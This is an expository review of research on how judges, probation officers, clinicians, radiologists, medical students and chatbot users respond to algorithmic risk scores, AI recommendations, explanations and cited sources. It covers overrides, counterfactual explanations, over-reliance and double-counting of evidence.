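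In an earlier trial, risk assessment recommendations did not make a judge's cash-bail decisions more accurate (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2025). Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, warn that trials like this may be a poor guide to how judges would respond if they always had the score. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, for example, the one judge involved saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently might disregard a score that is missing half the time.

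In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the wider research and conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They find many overrides but little evidence about when overriding helps.

### Events that did not happen

The PSA's formula is public, but a judge reading one report may not notice how close a defendant is to a different recommendation. A counterfactual explanation might show, for example, that the county would have recommended lighter conditions for the shoplifter if he had been 23. A judge who learns that being slightly older would have changed the recommendation may give it less weight.

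Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, tested counterfactual explanations on eight sitting judges from two states that use the PSA. The judges had been on the bench for 16 years on average. In video interviews of about an hour, they thought aloud as they read reports on fictional defendants based on real cases from Iowa. They made a decision, saw the counterfactuals, and could then revise it. This method is good at revealing how people reason, but eight judges with about four cases each are too few to show how common that reasoning is.

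At first, the judges mistook the counterfactuals for facts about the defendant. When told that one more pending charge would lead to a stricter recommendation, one judge wanted to know what the charge was. Lists with changes in both directions, such as more and fewer missed court dates, caused more confusion because they seemed to contradict themselves when read as facts. One judge asked, "Is he the less one or is he the more one?"

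The judges disregarded the changes once the researchers explained that these were hypothetical. One judge then asked the question in the paper's title. The researchers gave the last four judges a live presentation on how to use the explanations, and nearly all of them could then explain a counterfactual correctly, but this made no difference to their decisions.

The judge's question was a reasonable one to ask about the defendant, since a hypothetical missed hearing is no evidence about whether he will turn up in court. The counterfactual was evidence about the PSA, but the judges did not see assessing the PSA as part of their job. Yacoby and colleagues suggest that legal training contributed to this. Lawyers constantly ask what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, such as whether a pedestrian would have escaped injury if the driver had braked, but they do not ask how a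 case would have gone if the defendant had been someone with a different past.

One judge rejected the score on its merits, calling the PSA "totally, totally not valid for domestic violence cases". This claim about the tool's accuracy may be wrong, but a court could check it against what happened to defendants in such cases. The judges who ignored the counterfactual explanations made no claim about accuracy, and they could ignore them whether they had followed the recommendation or overridden it.

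Another judge objected to the score itself because of a misunderstanding about how it was calculated. A defendant aged 20 or under, with no criminal record, had a new-arrest score of 2. The judge had the factors on the page but thought that the score counted charges, and could not see how a single charge could produce a 2. In the published table, being under 23 is worth two points, and two points make a score of 2.

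Only one of the eight, a judge, described using counterfactuals roughly as the researchers had hoped. If a single factor could move a recommendation from a monthly phone call to electronic monitoring, this judge would want to know why the PSA was so sensitive to it. The judge might also use the list to decide what to ask about in court, such as the circumstances of an old missed hearing.

Several judges said they cared more about the factors than the scores. One checked the individual factors when a score was between 3 and 5 but was willing to accept a 1 or a 6, much as the Colorado caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle. These judges used the inputs to form their own judgement, which they then compared with the recommendation.

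### Scoring decisions when some outcomes are missing

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined whether such judgements beat the algorithm, using data on 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city had its own tool, which also scored defendants from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing court and of being arrested again. Judges were trained in the points system and received a report with the scores, the factors behind them and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

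As with refused loans, nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, and a judge can appear to make good decisions by releasing very few people. The researchers dealt with these problems in three steps.

First, they compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If she releases 80% of defendants, the fair comparison is with the 80% the algorithm scores as safest. She will have detained some of these people, so their outcomes are missing.

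The second step estimates the missing outcomes. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within a given shift, so all judges dealt with similar defendants. Suppose that, among defendants below some risk score, judges who release 80% see 12% of them miss court or get arrested again, and judges who release 90% see 13%. Extending the line to a judge who releases everybody gives 14%, an estimate for the whole group that includes the people whom other judges detained. (These figures are invented, and the real calculation fits a line through all 62 judges.)

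Finally, the researchers repeated this for a range of risk scores and estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, after allowing for the luck involved when a judge has few cases. At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%.

An estimated 69% of judges even did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. This figure is much less certain than the 90%, with a standard error of 14 points compared with 6. It depends on comparing the released defendants, 15.9% of whom missed court or were arrested again, with an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have done so if released. If both figures are right, the 17% who stayed in jail would have had a misconduct rate of about 9%, so judges were, surprisingly, detaining people who were safer than average.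 But a one-point error in the 14.7% would change the 9% by about six points.

Even when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The weighting matters because the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but they could have cared more about violence than about missed hearings.

All the judges saw the factors, so the study cannot establish that seeing them caused the bad overrides. It does show that a full list of inputs and training in the point system were not enough to make most judges' overrides accurate.

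### The judges who beat the algorithm

The remaining 10% of judges improved on the algorithm, and were fairer as well as more accurate, according to the abstract of the journal version of Angelova and colleagues' paper. Years of experience, a law degree, political affiliation and how often a judge overrode the algorithm did not predict who would do well. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this was one of eight characteristics tested and the result was only just statistically significant.

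The better judges weighed the algorithm's inputs much as the other judges did, and both groups overrode it for defendants who looked similar on paper. The difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm lacked. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a model that imitated judges' release decisions using only the algorithm's inputs. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so the other information they considered was useful. The remaining judges did worse than the model of theirs, and would have made better decisions by weighing the algorithm's inputs in their usual way every time and ignoring everything else in the report.

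Those judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and not enough to warnings from pretrial officers, such as one about a threat to a victim. After a case in which an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, and misconduct among those they released did not fall. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as more important than the better judges did, and mental health, drug use and money as less important.

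When a judge sets bail, a defendant's release depends partly on whether they can pay. A low-risk defendant who can't raise $500 stays in jail, while a dangerous one who has the money goes home. The better judges set bail less often and required treatment or counselling more often. Treatment may itself prevent misconduct, so some of these judges' advantage could come from requiring it rather than from choosing well whom to release.

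### Probation officers who fill in the inputs

Federal probation officers know a score's inputs even better, because they enter them. For each person they supervise after a conviction, they score 15 items about criminal history, work and education, drugs and alcohol, social networks and attitude to supervision. The total, from 0 to 18, puts the person in one of four risk levels: low, low/moderate, moderate or high. An officer who disagrees can choose another level with a supervisor's approval.

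Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (2016), looked at 58,524 assessments from 2012 and 2013. Officers overrode 9.4% of them, and only about 2% of those overrides lowered the level. The next table shows the share of people arrested again within a year:

| Level according to the tool | Officer kept the level | Officer raised it to high |
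|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| High | 32.0% | – |

People whom officers moved to the top risk level were arrested about as often as the tool had predicted, and much less often than people the tool itself had placed at that level.

Some overrides could have been correct but looked mistaken because closer supervision prevented crimes. Officers averaged 3.1 contacts a month with low-risk people they had moved to the top level, or with people who knew them, compared with 1.1 for others at low risk. Those moved up were also far more likely to receive treatment. But closer supervision is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because people whom the tool rated as high risk had 3.3 contacts a month and 32% of them were still arrested.

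About two-thirds of the overrides were policy overrides, which officers could make without a special justification. Judicial policy allowed them for four groups: people convicted of sex offences, persistently violent people, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long records. It recommended starting everyone convicted of a sex offence at the highest level while the officer investigated. All other overrides were discretionary, and the officer had to justify them in writing.

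Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, measured the effect of each type on accuracy, using 259,571 people assessed up to 2017. Their measure, the area under the curve, can be read as follows. Pick one person who was arrested again within two years and one who was not. The measure is the probability that the first had the higher level, with a tie counting as half. A coin toss would score 0.5. These are the results for people with overrides:

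| Type of override | Share of everyone assessed | Accuracy of the tool's level | Accuracy of the officer's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sex offence | 4.8% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other | 0.7% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 5.1% | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The fall to 0.51 is weak evidence about officers' judgement. They put 93% of the people with sex-offence overrides in the top level, so nearly every pair of people tied. The policy was at fault and has since changed. Officers must now finish a background investigation before they assign a level. The drop from 0.67 to 0.63 is better evidence about discretion. It is much smaller, but the overrides still reduced accuracy when they were supposed to add what the tool had missed.

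Such losses may have causes other than officers' severity. In a Canadian study that Cohen and colleagues cite, most of the 237 overrides lowered the risk level, and accuracy still fell. Among young people in Ohio, the drop in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

### What a written reason does

Having to write down a reason might make an officer reconsider, or it might only help her defend a decision she has already made.

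The requirement can discourage people from overriding, as it did some of Allegheny County's screeners. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this kind of reluctance mathematically, treating a recommendation as a default that people are penalized for departing from. One of their examples is a judge who hesitates to overrule a high-risk score. Such a penalty deters good overrides as well as bad ones. It may also deter downward overrides more than upward ones, because an officer who lowers someone's risk level might be blamed for a later crime, while one who raises it is unlikely to be. That would fit how rare downward overrides are in the federal system.

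Federal officers' discretionary overrides also tended to change risk levels less than policy overrides did. In the 2016 study, three-quarters of discretionary overrides for low-risk people raised the level by one step, while most policy overrides for sex offences raised it to the highest level. But the policy had recommended that level, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of having to write.

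The reasons officers gave suggest that having to give them was not much of an obstacle. In the 2020 study, over half of the rationales for discretionary overrides concerned things the tool had already scored, such as drug problems, criminal history and employment. Cohen and colleagues call this double-counting. Officers may have meant that the tool gave these facts too little weight, and in a particular case they could have been right, but their changes made the risk levels less accurate overall. Supervisors had to approve each of these overrides, so their review did not stop them either.

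Officers also did not seem to mind writing explanations. In the 2016 study, 45% of the 3,121 overrides submitted as discretionary turned out to have a policy reason, so officers had written an explanation when they could have ticked a box. Cohen and colleagues think ticking a box may have felt to officers like a limit on their professional autonomy. The Swedish caseworkers' overrides also did harm overall, even though some required a recorded reason.

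Some of the reasons officers gave concerned workload rather than risk, such as electronic monitoring and collecting fines, which take up their time whether or not the person is dangerous. Raising the risk level may have been a sensible way to get more hours for a demanding case, but it made the level a worse prediction. A separate entry for workload would have kept it out of the risk level.

None of these studies compared officers who had to give a reason with similar officers who did not, so the effect of the requirement is unknown. The recorded reasons did at least allow researchers to find the double-counting. A more demanding form could require officers to name a fact the tool lacks and state how far it should change the risk level, as in the experiments where forecasters gave only an adjustment. A supervisor could then return a form that cited a long criminal record, which the tool already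 counts.

Cohen and colleagues recommend that officers use overrides sparingly rather than lose them altogether. Officers who could not override a score might supervise low-risk people more closely anyway, or adjust their answers to the 15 items to get the total they wanted, as Allegheny County feared its screeners would.

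## Clinicians who ignore, weigh or overrule a recommendation

Court and probation records show when somebody departed from a score, but rarely how much thought they gave it first. To observe that directly, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while using a model that recommends treatment for sepsis. Some ignored the advice, some overrode it, and half followed part of a recommendation and changed the rest.

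### Four ways to use a sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Besides treating the infection, doctors support the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with drugs called vasopressors, and they often disagree about how much of each to give. The model in the study was a copy of the AI Clinician, a research system that sorts patients into 750 groups by their vital signs and test results. For each group, it considers 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses and recommends the one with the best estimated survival. Nobody had tested it on patients during their treatment.

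Each clinician made decisions about four real patients from hospital records. For the first they had no AI, and for the second they saw only a recommendation. The third came with a SHAP chart of the five measurements that most affected which group the patient was placed in. The fourth came with a chart comparing five possible treatments and showing how often clinicians had chosen each one for similar patients. The researchers deliberately picked moments when the model disagreed with common practice.

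They then sorted the clinicians by how the advice had affected their 72 decisions with AI:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Decisions the advice did not affect | Decisions that followed part of it | Decisions that followed all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiate | 12 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Consider | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Trust | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The seven clinicians in the "ignore" group were usually sure of their own plan, but they ignored the advice entirely, without mentioning it, in only three of their 21 decisions. More often they criticised it without reconsidering their own view, and some became less confident but kept their plan. Most of these decisions look more like overrides than ignored advice, though a clinician who reads a recommendation only to find fault with it has not considered it very seriously.

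Negotiators might accept the fluids and refuse the vasopressor, or use the model's dose once they agreed on the treatment. One agreed with both treatments but wanted to give fluids first and add the vasopressor a couple of hours later if the fluids didn't work. Clinicians in the "consider" group accepted or rejected the whole recommendation, and accepted it when they were unsure. The two in the "trust" group accepted at least part of every recommendation.

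Agreement rates alone don't show how clinicians used the recommendations. In the 72 decisions made with AI, clinicians chose the same treatments as the model about 42% of the time (roughly 30 decisions), but they changed their whole decision to match it in only 12. Many of the other matches probably came from clinicians who already agreed with the model, since those who had not seen the recommendation matched it 33% of the time.

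### What the explanations changed

Clinicians rated the model more highly when it came with a SHAP chart, but they did not follow it more often. Compared with the bare recommendation, they rated it 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points more positive. They fully agreed with the model in about 42% of decisions in both conditions. However, with only 24 decisions in each condition, the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. The conditions also always came in the same order, so some of the improvement in ratings may reflect growing familiarity with the tool.

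Explanations also made the cases seem harder. One clinician had assumed that a recommendation depended on the pressure in a large vein near the heart, but the chart listed a change in blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. Trying to work out where the advice came from took extra effort. Another clinician could not see why a low value of the same measure should favour fluids over vasopressors, and went against the model's advice.

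Clinicians could not have answered that question from the chart, because it covered only the first half of the calculation. It showed why the model had put a patient in a particular group, not why patients in that group should receive fluids. A clinician who read it as a list of reasons for the treatment would find some of them baffling, even if the advice was good. The chart of alternative treatments was closer to what clinicians wanted to know, and one decided because of it to give fluids instead of restarting a vasopressor.

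Other objections did not depend on an explanation. The model sometimes recommended 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". The dose was small because the developers had divided past doses into five ranges, and most four-hour periods in the records probably involved little fluid. Clinicians were right to find the dose odd, but that doesn't prove the choice between fluids and vasopressors was wrong.

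Eleven clinicians said that they would want to examine the patient before deciding. One test is to raise the patient's legs, which sends blood back towards the heart and shows whether more fluid is likely to help. The result would have been private information, because the model did not have it, but the clinicians in the study did not have it either. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore could not observe the overrides that might have been best justified. They also could not say which decisions were right, because nobody knows how these patients would have done with another treatment.

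### Three radiology departments

Doctors who get no explanation can still examine a recommendation if they have something to check it against. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent more than 500 hours observing radiologists at a large American teaching hospital, starting in 2019. Three departments used AI tools built on neural networks, none of which gave reasons for their results. Published studies had found all three tools about as good as radiologists. The radiologists formed their own opinion of each scan before they looked at the tool's result, which usually differed from theirs.

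Only the lung specialists regularly used the results. Their tool circled possible nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, on CT scans. When it circled something they had not marked, the radiologists zoomed in, scrolled through neighbouring slices of the scan to see whether the spot was part of a blood vessel, changed the contrast and looked at older scans. One radiologist did this for three unexpected circles, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Lebovitz and colleagues call these habits "interrogation practices". The radiologists could not find out why the tool had circled a spot, but they could check the scan for a nodule there.

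The breast specialists' tool also marked places on an image, but the specialists usually glanced at the marks and dismissed them. They read scans for over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. They also found it harder to judge whether an abnormality was malignant than to spot it, and another mark didn't help much with that. A missing mark was no more useful, because a radiologist worried about a spot would not cancel a biopsy just because the tool hadn't marked it.

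In the third department, radiologists estimated the age of children's bones by comparing an X-ray of the hand with textbook pictures, one for each year of age. The tool gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months, and nobody could tell how it had arrived at the extra months. One radiologist put a boy between 8 and 9, saw that the tool put him close to 10, and checked the X-ray against the textbook again to find out why. She found nothing new and kept her answer. The tool's developers could have provided maps of the areas of the X-ray that mattered most to each result, but the hospital had not installed them.

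Lebovitz and colleagues group the breast and bone-age departments together as "unengaged", but the difference between ignoring and overriding suggests separating them. The breast specialists often came close to ignoring the marks, while the radiologist who rechecked the boy's X-ray considered the tool's answer and rejected it for lack of support. Radiologists in all three departments opened the results, so the hospital's software would not have shown this difference, and a log of who opened a score is weak evidence that anyone used it.

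Ignoring most of a tool's marks can be reasonable if years of experience have shown that they seldom matter. The breast specialists thought the marks seldom mattered, but they rarely learned what later happened to their patients, so they could not be sure. The study did not measure accuracy, so it is also unclear whether the lung specialists' extra work made them more accurate.

Unlike the stock allocators at Tapestry, most of these radiologists set aside advice from a model whose reasoning they could not question. One asked, "How can you trust the machine that much?" The allocators knew that colleagues had helped test their model, and a badly stocked shop is a much smaller problem than a missed cancer. A radiologist is also personally responsible for the diagnosis.

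*Critical Engagement* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that medical AI should let practitioners understand how it reaches its recommendations so that they can engage with them critically. The lung specialists did so to some extent without knowing the tool's reasoning, because they had detailed scans and were willing to take the time.

### Radiologists who moved towards a better model and did not improve

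Clinicians who move towards a model's answer do not always make a better diagnosis, even when the model is more accurate than they are. In Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues' *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays in four ways: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions added, with the patient's history added, and with both added. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Radiologists gave the probability of each medical condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or further tests. The researchers compared their answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

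The AI, an image classifier from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, the gap between their probability estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the patient's history, which the AI did not use, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average combined two opposite effects. Radiologists did better with the AI's predictions when these put the probability of a condition close to zero, and worse when they put it somewhere in the middle. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, which alone would not have made them worse, because even too small an adjustment in the right direction is an improvement. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the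 same X-ray.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a certain lung condition. A shadow appears on the X-rays of 60 of those 100, and of 90 of the 900 healthy patients. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the probability at 60 out of 150, or 40%. The AI's estimate is based only on the same shadow, so it is also 40%. Because the estimate is the same for all 150 patients with the shadow, it adds no information, and the radiologist should stay at 40%.

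If she treats the AI's 40% as a second, independent test, she will reason that it would also be positive for 36 of the 60 sick patients (60%) but for only 9 of the 90 healthy ones (10%). She will then put the probability at 36 out of 45, or 80%, because she has counted the shadow twice.

Giving the AI less weight reduces this error without removing it. The researchers describe the radiologists' behaviour with a formula for the odds, meaning the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is not. In simplified form it is:

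final odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26

If someone gave each source full weight, both powers would be 1. The radiologist's own odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. The AI's evidence has a strength of 6, because the shadow is six times as common among the sick as among the healthy. The formula gives odds of about 1.1, or a probability of 53%. The AI's evidence should not have changed the radiologist's estimate, but it added 13 percentage points even at about a quarter of its full weight.

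The same mistake can also move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI sees everything she sees, also recognises harmless shadows, and gives this patient a probability of 25%. She has no history to add, so she should lower her estimate from 40% to 25%. But 10% of all patients have the condition, so if she treats the AI's 25% as independent evidence, she will take it as a further reason for concern. Her estimate would rise to 67% if she gave the prediction full weight, and to 48% with the estimated weights. Similarly, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised the estimates of the radiologists in the experiment on average, when correct reasoning would have lowered them.

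The researchers inferred this second mistake by testing which model of reasoning best fitted the pattern of answers. Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. This doesn't fit another explanation the researchers considered, that radiologists might revise their estimates only upwards, perhaps from fear of being sued for a missed diagnosis.

All the participants were told that the AI used only the X-ray, so the experiment can't show whether this information helped. A similar sentence helped the forecasters who predicted demand from A and B, but A and B were separate numbers, so a forecaster could see exactly what the algorithm lacked. A radiologist who knows that the AI didn't use the patient's history still doesn't know how much of what she noticed in the image the AI's output already accounts for.

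Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it, unless training can correct these mistakes. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, argued for clearly separating the roles of AI and humans in a 2025 editorial with the cardiologist Eric Topol, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025).

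### Students who gave up the right diagnosis

The experienced clinicians in these studies often held on to their own views too firmly, while medical students gave theirs up too easily, and explanations made this worse when the AI was wrong. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, gave 257 students at a Chinese medical school 15 cases each. For each case, students divided 100 points among five possible diagnoses, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model released in 2024, was right about 73% of the time. About half of the students also saw its reasons, such as the symptoms that pointed to a diagnosis.

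Explanations raised the probability that students gave to the correct diagnosis by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. An earlier draft, Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, breaks the averages down by whether the student's first choice was right:

| First choice | AI's choice | Before the advice | After a bare recommendation | After an explained one |
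|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.6% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Most of the harm came from the recommendation itself. Among students who had started with the right diagnosis, a wrong recommendation without reasons lowered the probability of the right diagnosis by 44 points, and adding reasons lowered it by another 14.

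Some loss was justified, because a student can't know in advance which recommendations are wrong. Suppose she assigns a probability of 80% to the right diagnosis and 5% to each of the other four, and knows that the AI is right 73% of the time. If it recommends one of the other four, and its errors are spread evenly, she should still assign about 53% to the right diagnosis. The students ended far below that even without an explanation, so they relied too much on the advice.

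Explanations still helped overall, by about 3 points, because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong. If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would help on average with any AI that was right more than 44% of the time. A more accurate model would mislead students less often, but students used to good advice might find its rare errors even harder to reject.

A later trial with 111 novice students had less favourable results. Misleading explanations made the students less accurate, and correct ones were not significantly better than no explanation (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*).

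### Expertise and what there was to check

Expertise probably explains part of the difference between the students and the clinicians. In a study of skin conditions by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), explanations from a language model made lay users more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Experienced primary care physicians benefited whether the AI was right or wrong. Orson Xu, the lead author, says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the people who could gain most from AI are often the most easily misled by it.

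Professional experience does not reliably protect clinicians from bad advice. In a 2023 experiment by University of Michigan researchers, clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points, to 61.7%, when they received predictions from deliberately biased models. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level when clinicians also saw what the models had based their predictions on. One model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people, and its explanation highlighted body fat. To recognize the bias, a clinician had to understand both what the highlighting meant and why body fat was a bad reason for the diagnosis. Seniority did not explain the four patterns in the sepsis study either, and the two clinicians who always accepted some of the advice were both senior physicians.

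The explanations also differed in what people could check. When the AI circles a spot on a CT scan, a lung specialist can look there and find a blood vessel. A written explanation is harder to test. If the AI diagnoses appendicitis because the patient has pain in the lower right abdomen and a high white blood cell count, a student who finds both in the file may feel that she has verified the diagnosis. But she has confirmed only the findings, and an ectopic pregnancy can cause pain in the same place. To reject the advice, she has to think of the alternative herself and know which test would tell the two apart. The sepsis chart, by contrast, gave clinicians little reason to change their minds because it listed measurements without connecting them to a treatment.

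Forming an opinion first does not seem to explain the difference. The students recorded their probabilities before they saw any advice, and the hospital's radiologists also made up their minds first, but the students deferred to the advice and most of the radiologists did not. Forming an opinion first may still help a little, because Xu and colleagues found that both lay users and physicians did worse with wrong advice when they saw it before making their own diagnosis.

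No single experiment has given students and specialists the same cases and kinds of explanation while also varying how easily they could check the reasons. In the existing studies, the students mostly read arguments and the specialists mostly looked at images and charts, so the effect of expertise is hard to separate from the effect of the explanation's form.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support* (Miller, 2023) proposes replacing recommendations with evidence for and against each option the user is considering. The student with the appendicitis case would also see the evidence against appendicitis and for an ectopic pregnancy. Miller intends this for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to explore, which would rule out a department where radiologists spend less than three minutes on each patient.

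## Chatbot users shown the sources behind an answer

The medical students saw GPT-4o's reasons for a diagnosis, which were part of the model's output. Many chatbots also show some of their inputs, as links to web pages. Users can open the links to check the answer against something the model did not write, but most don't.

### The inputs of a language model

A language model draws on three kinds of material. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice she must give before moving out. The prompt includes her question, any instructions the company adds, and any notes from earlier conversations. If the chatbot searches the web, the pages it retrieves are also inputs. The answer also depends on the training data, the large collection of text from which the model learned. Training data resembles the past loans a bank uses to fit its formula more than the facts in a loan application.

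A tenant who asks a chatbot for advice can reread her question and notice that she forgot to mention her fixed-term contract, which only she knows about until she types it. The chatbot can list the pages it found. Showing her the training data would be much harder, because even with a complete list she could not tell which parts had affected this answer.

The links are an imperfect record of what the model read. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites research that distinguishes the pages a chatbot visits from the pages it cites, and warns against treating the citations as a complete record. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested seven search-using systems on the same search results. Depending on the system, 2.6% to 76% of answers came from the short extracts on the results page, without the model opening any page. Links are not a sign of accuracy either. When told to cite their sources,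 GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash included a link in about 98% of answers, but *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that citing sources and being right did not go together.

A written explanation is even weaker evidence of where an answer came from. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses "explanation" to mean text that supports an answer, whether or not it describes how the model reached it. The tenant's chatbot might get "one month" from patterns in its training data and then add a paragraph about tenancy law. That paragraph could be a good argument for the answer but a false account of how the chatbot reached it. When 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud, many, especially those who knew little about language models, took its responses as fairly faithful descriptions of how it had reached its answers.

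### Ten passages or one paragraph

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared showing people source passages with showing them a chatbot's explanation. Eighty people each judged 20 claims, half of them false, which other people had written to be hard to check. For each claim, the researchers gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) ten Wikipedia passages and asked for a verdict with a short explanation. One group saw the passages, another saw the explanation and a third saw both. A fourth group saw two paragraphs by ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. A fifth group had no help.

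People were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. The explanation was much quicker to use, at 1.0 minute per claim compared with 2.5 for the passages. But ChatGPT was wrong about 22% of the claims, and on those the explanation did harm:

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
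| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People who read ChatGPT's explanation would still have done slightly better by always agreeing with its verdict, which was right 78% of the time. In every 100 claims, they rejected about 8 of the 22 wrong verdicts and 10 of the 78 right ones.

Participants' written reasons help explain this. In 41% of the cases where they correctly rejected an explanation, they had noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in the Bronx. When people rejected a correct explanation, the most common reason was their own knowledge or a guess. One participant had visited Alcatraz and seemed to remember hearing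 about a music room for well-behaved prisoners, but the claim was false.

Adding the passages to the explanation raised the time per claim to 2.7 minutes. It did not significantly improve accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong, though with 16 people in each group the study could easily have missed a real improvement. People who had only the passages were more accurate on these claims, but they had not seen ChatGPT's verdict. Seeing the verdict could therefore have lowered accuracy even without the explanation supporting it.

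In a later experiment, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026, *To Believe or Not To Believe*) gave every participant the answer and varied only the supporting material. Participants checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the details were wrong. People shown three relevant passages judged the details about as accurately as people shown the full article, and did so faster. An explanation from gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, also saved time but made people less likely to detect errors. The researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong.

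### Links and contradictions

In Kim and colleagues' main experiment, 308 people answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population. Each question came with a response from "Theta", a fictional chatbot whose text the researchers had produced with tools based on GPT-4o. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four. Its responses came with an explanation, with three links, with both or with neither, and every participant saw each combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The table shows how often people agreed with Theta:

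| Response | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Links made them agree more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. Averaged across both cases, people answered about 53% of questions correctly with links alone, 48% with an explanation alone and 45% with a bare answer. These figures are low because the researchers made Theta wrong half the time and chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right.

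Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For instance, Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil, but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People still agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% otherwise. The researchers had not planned these contradictions, and they occurred in only three questions, which may have been easier in other ways.

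### How often people open the links

Participants opened at least one link in 26% of the responses that had any, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Some of that difference may be because careful people open more links. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so worse ones would probably have helped less.

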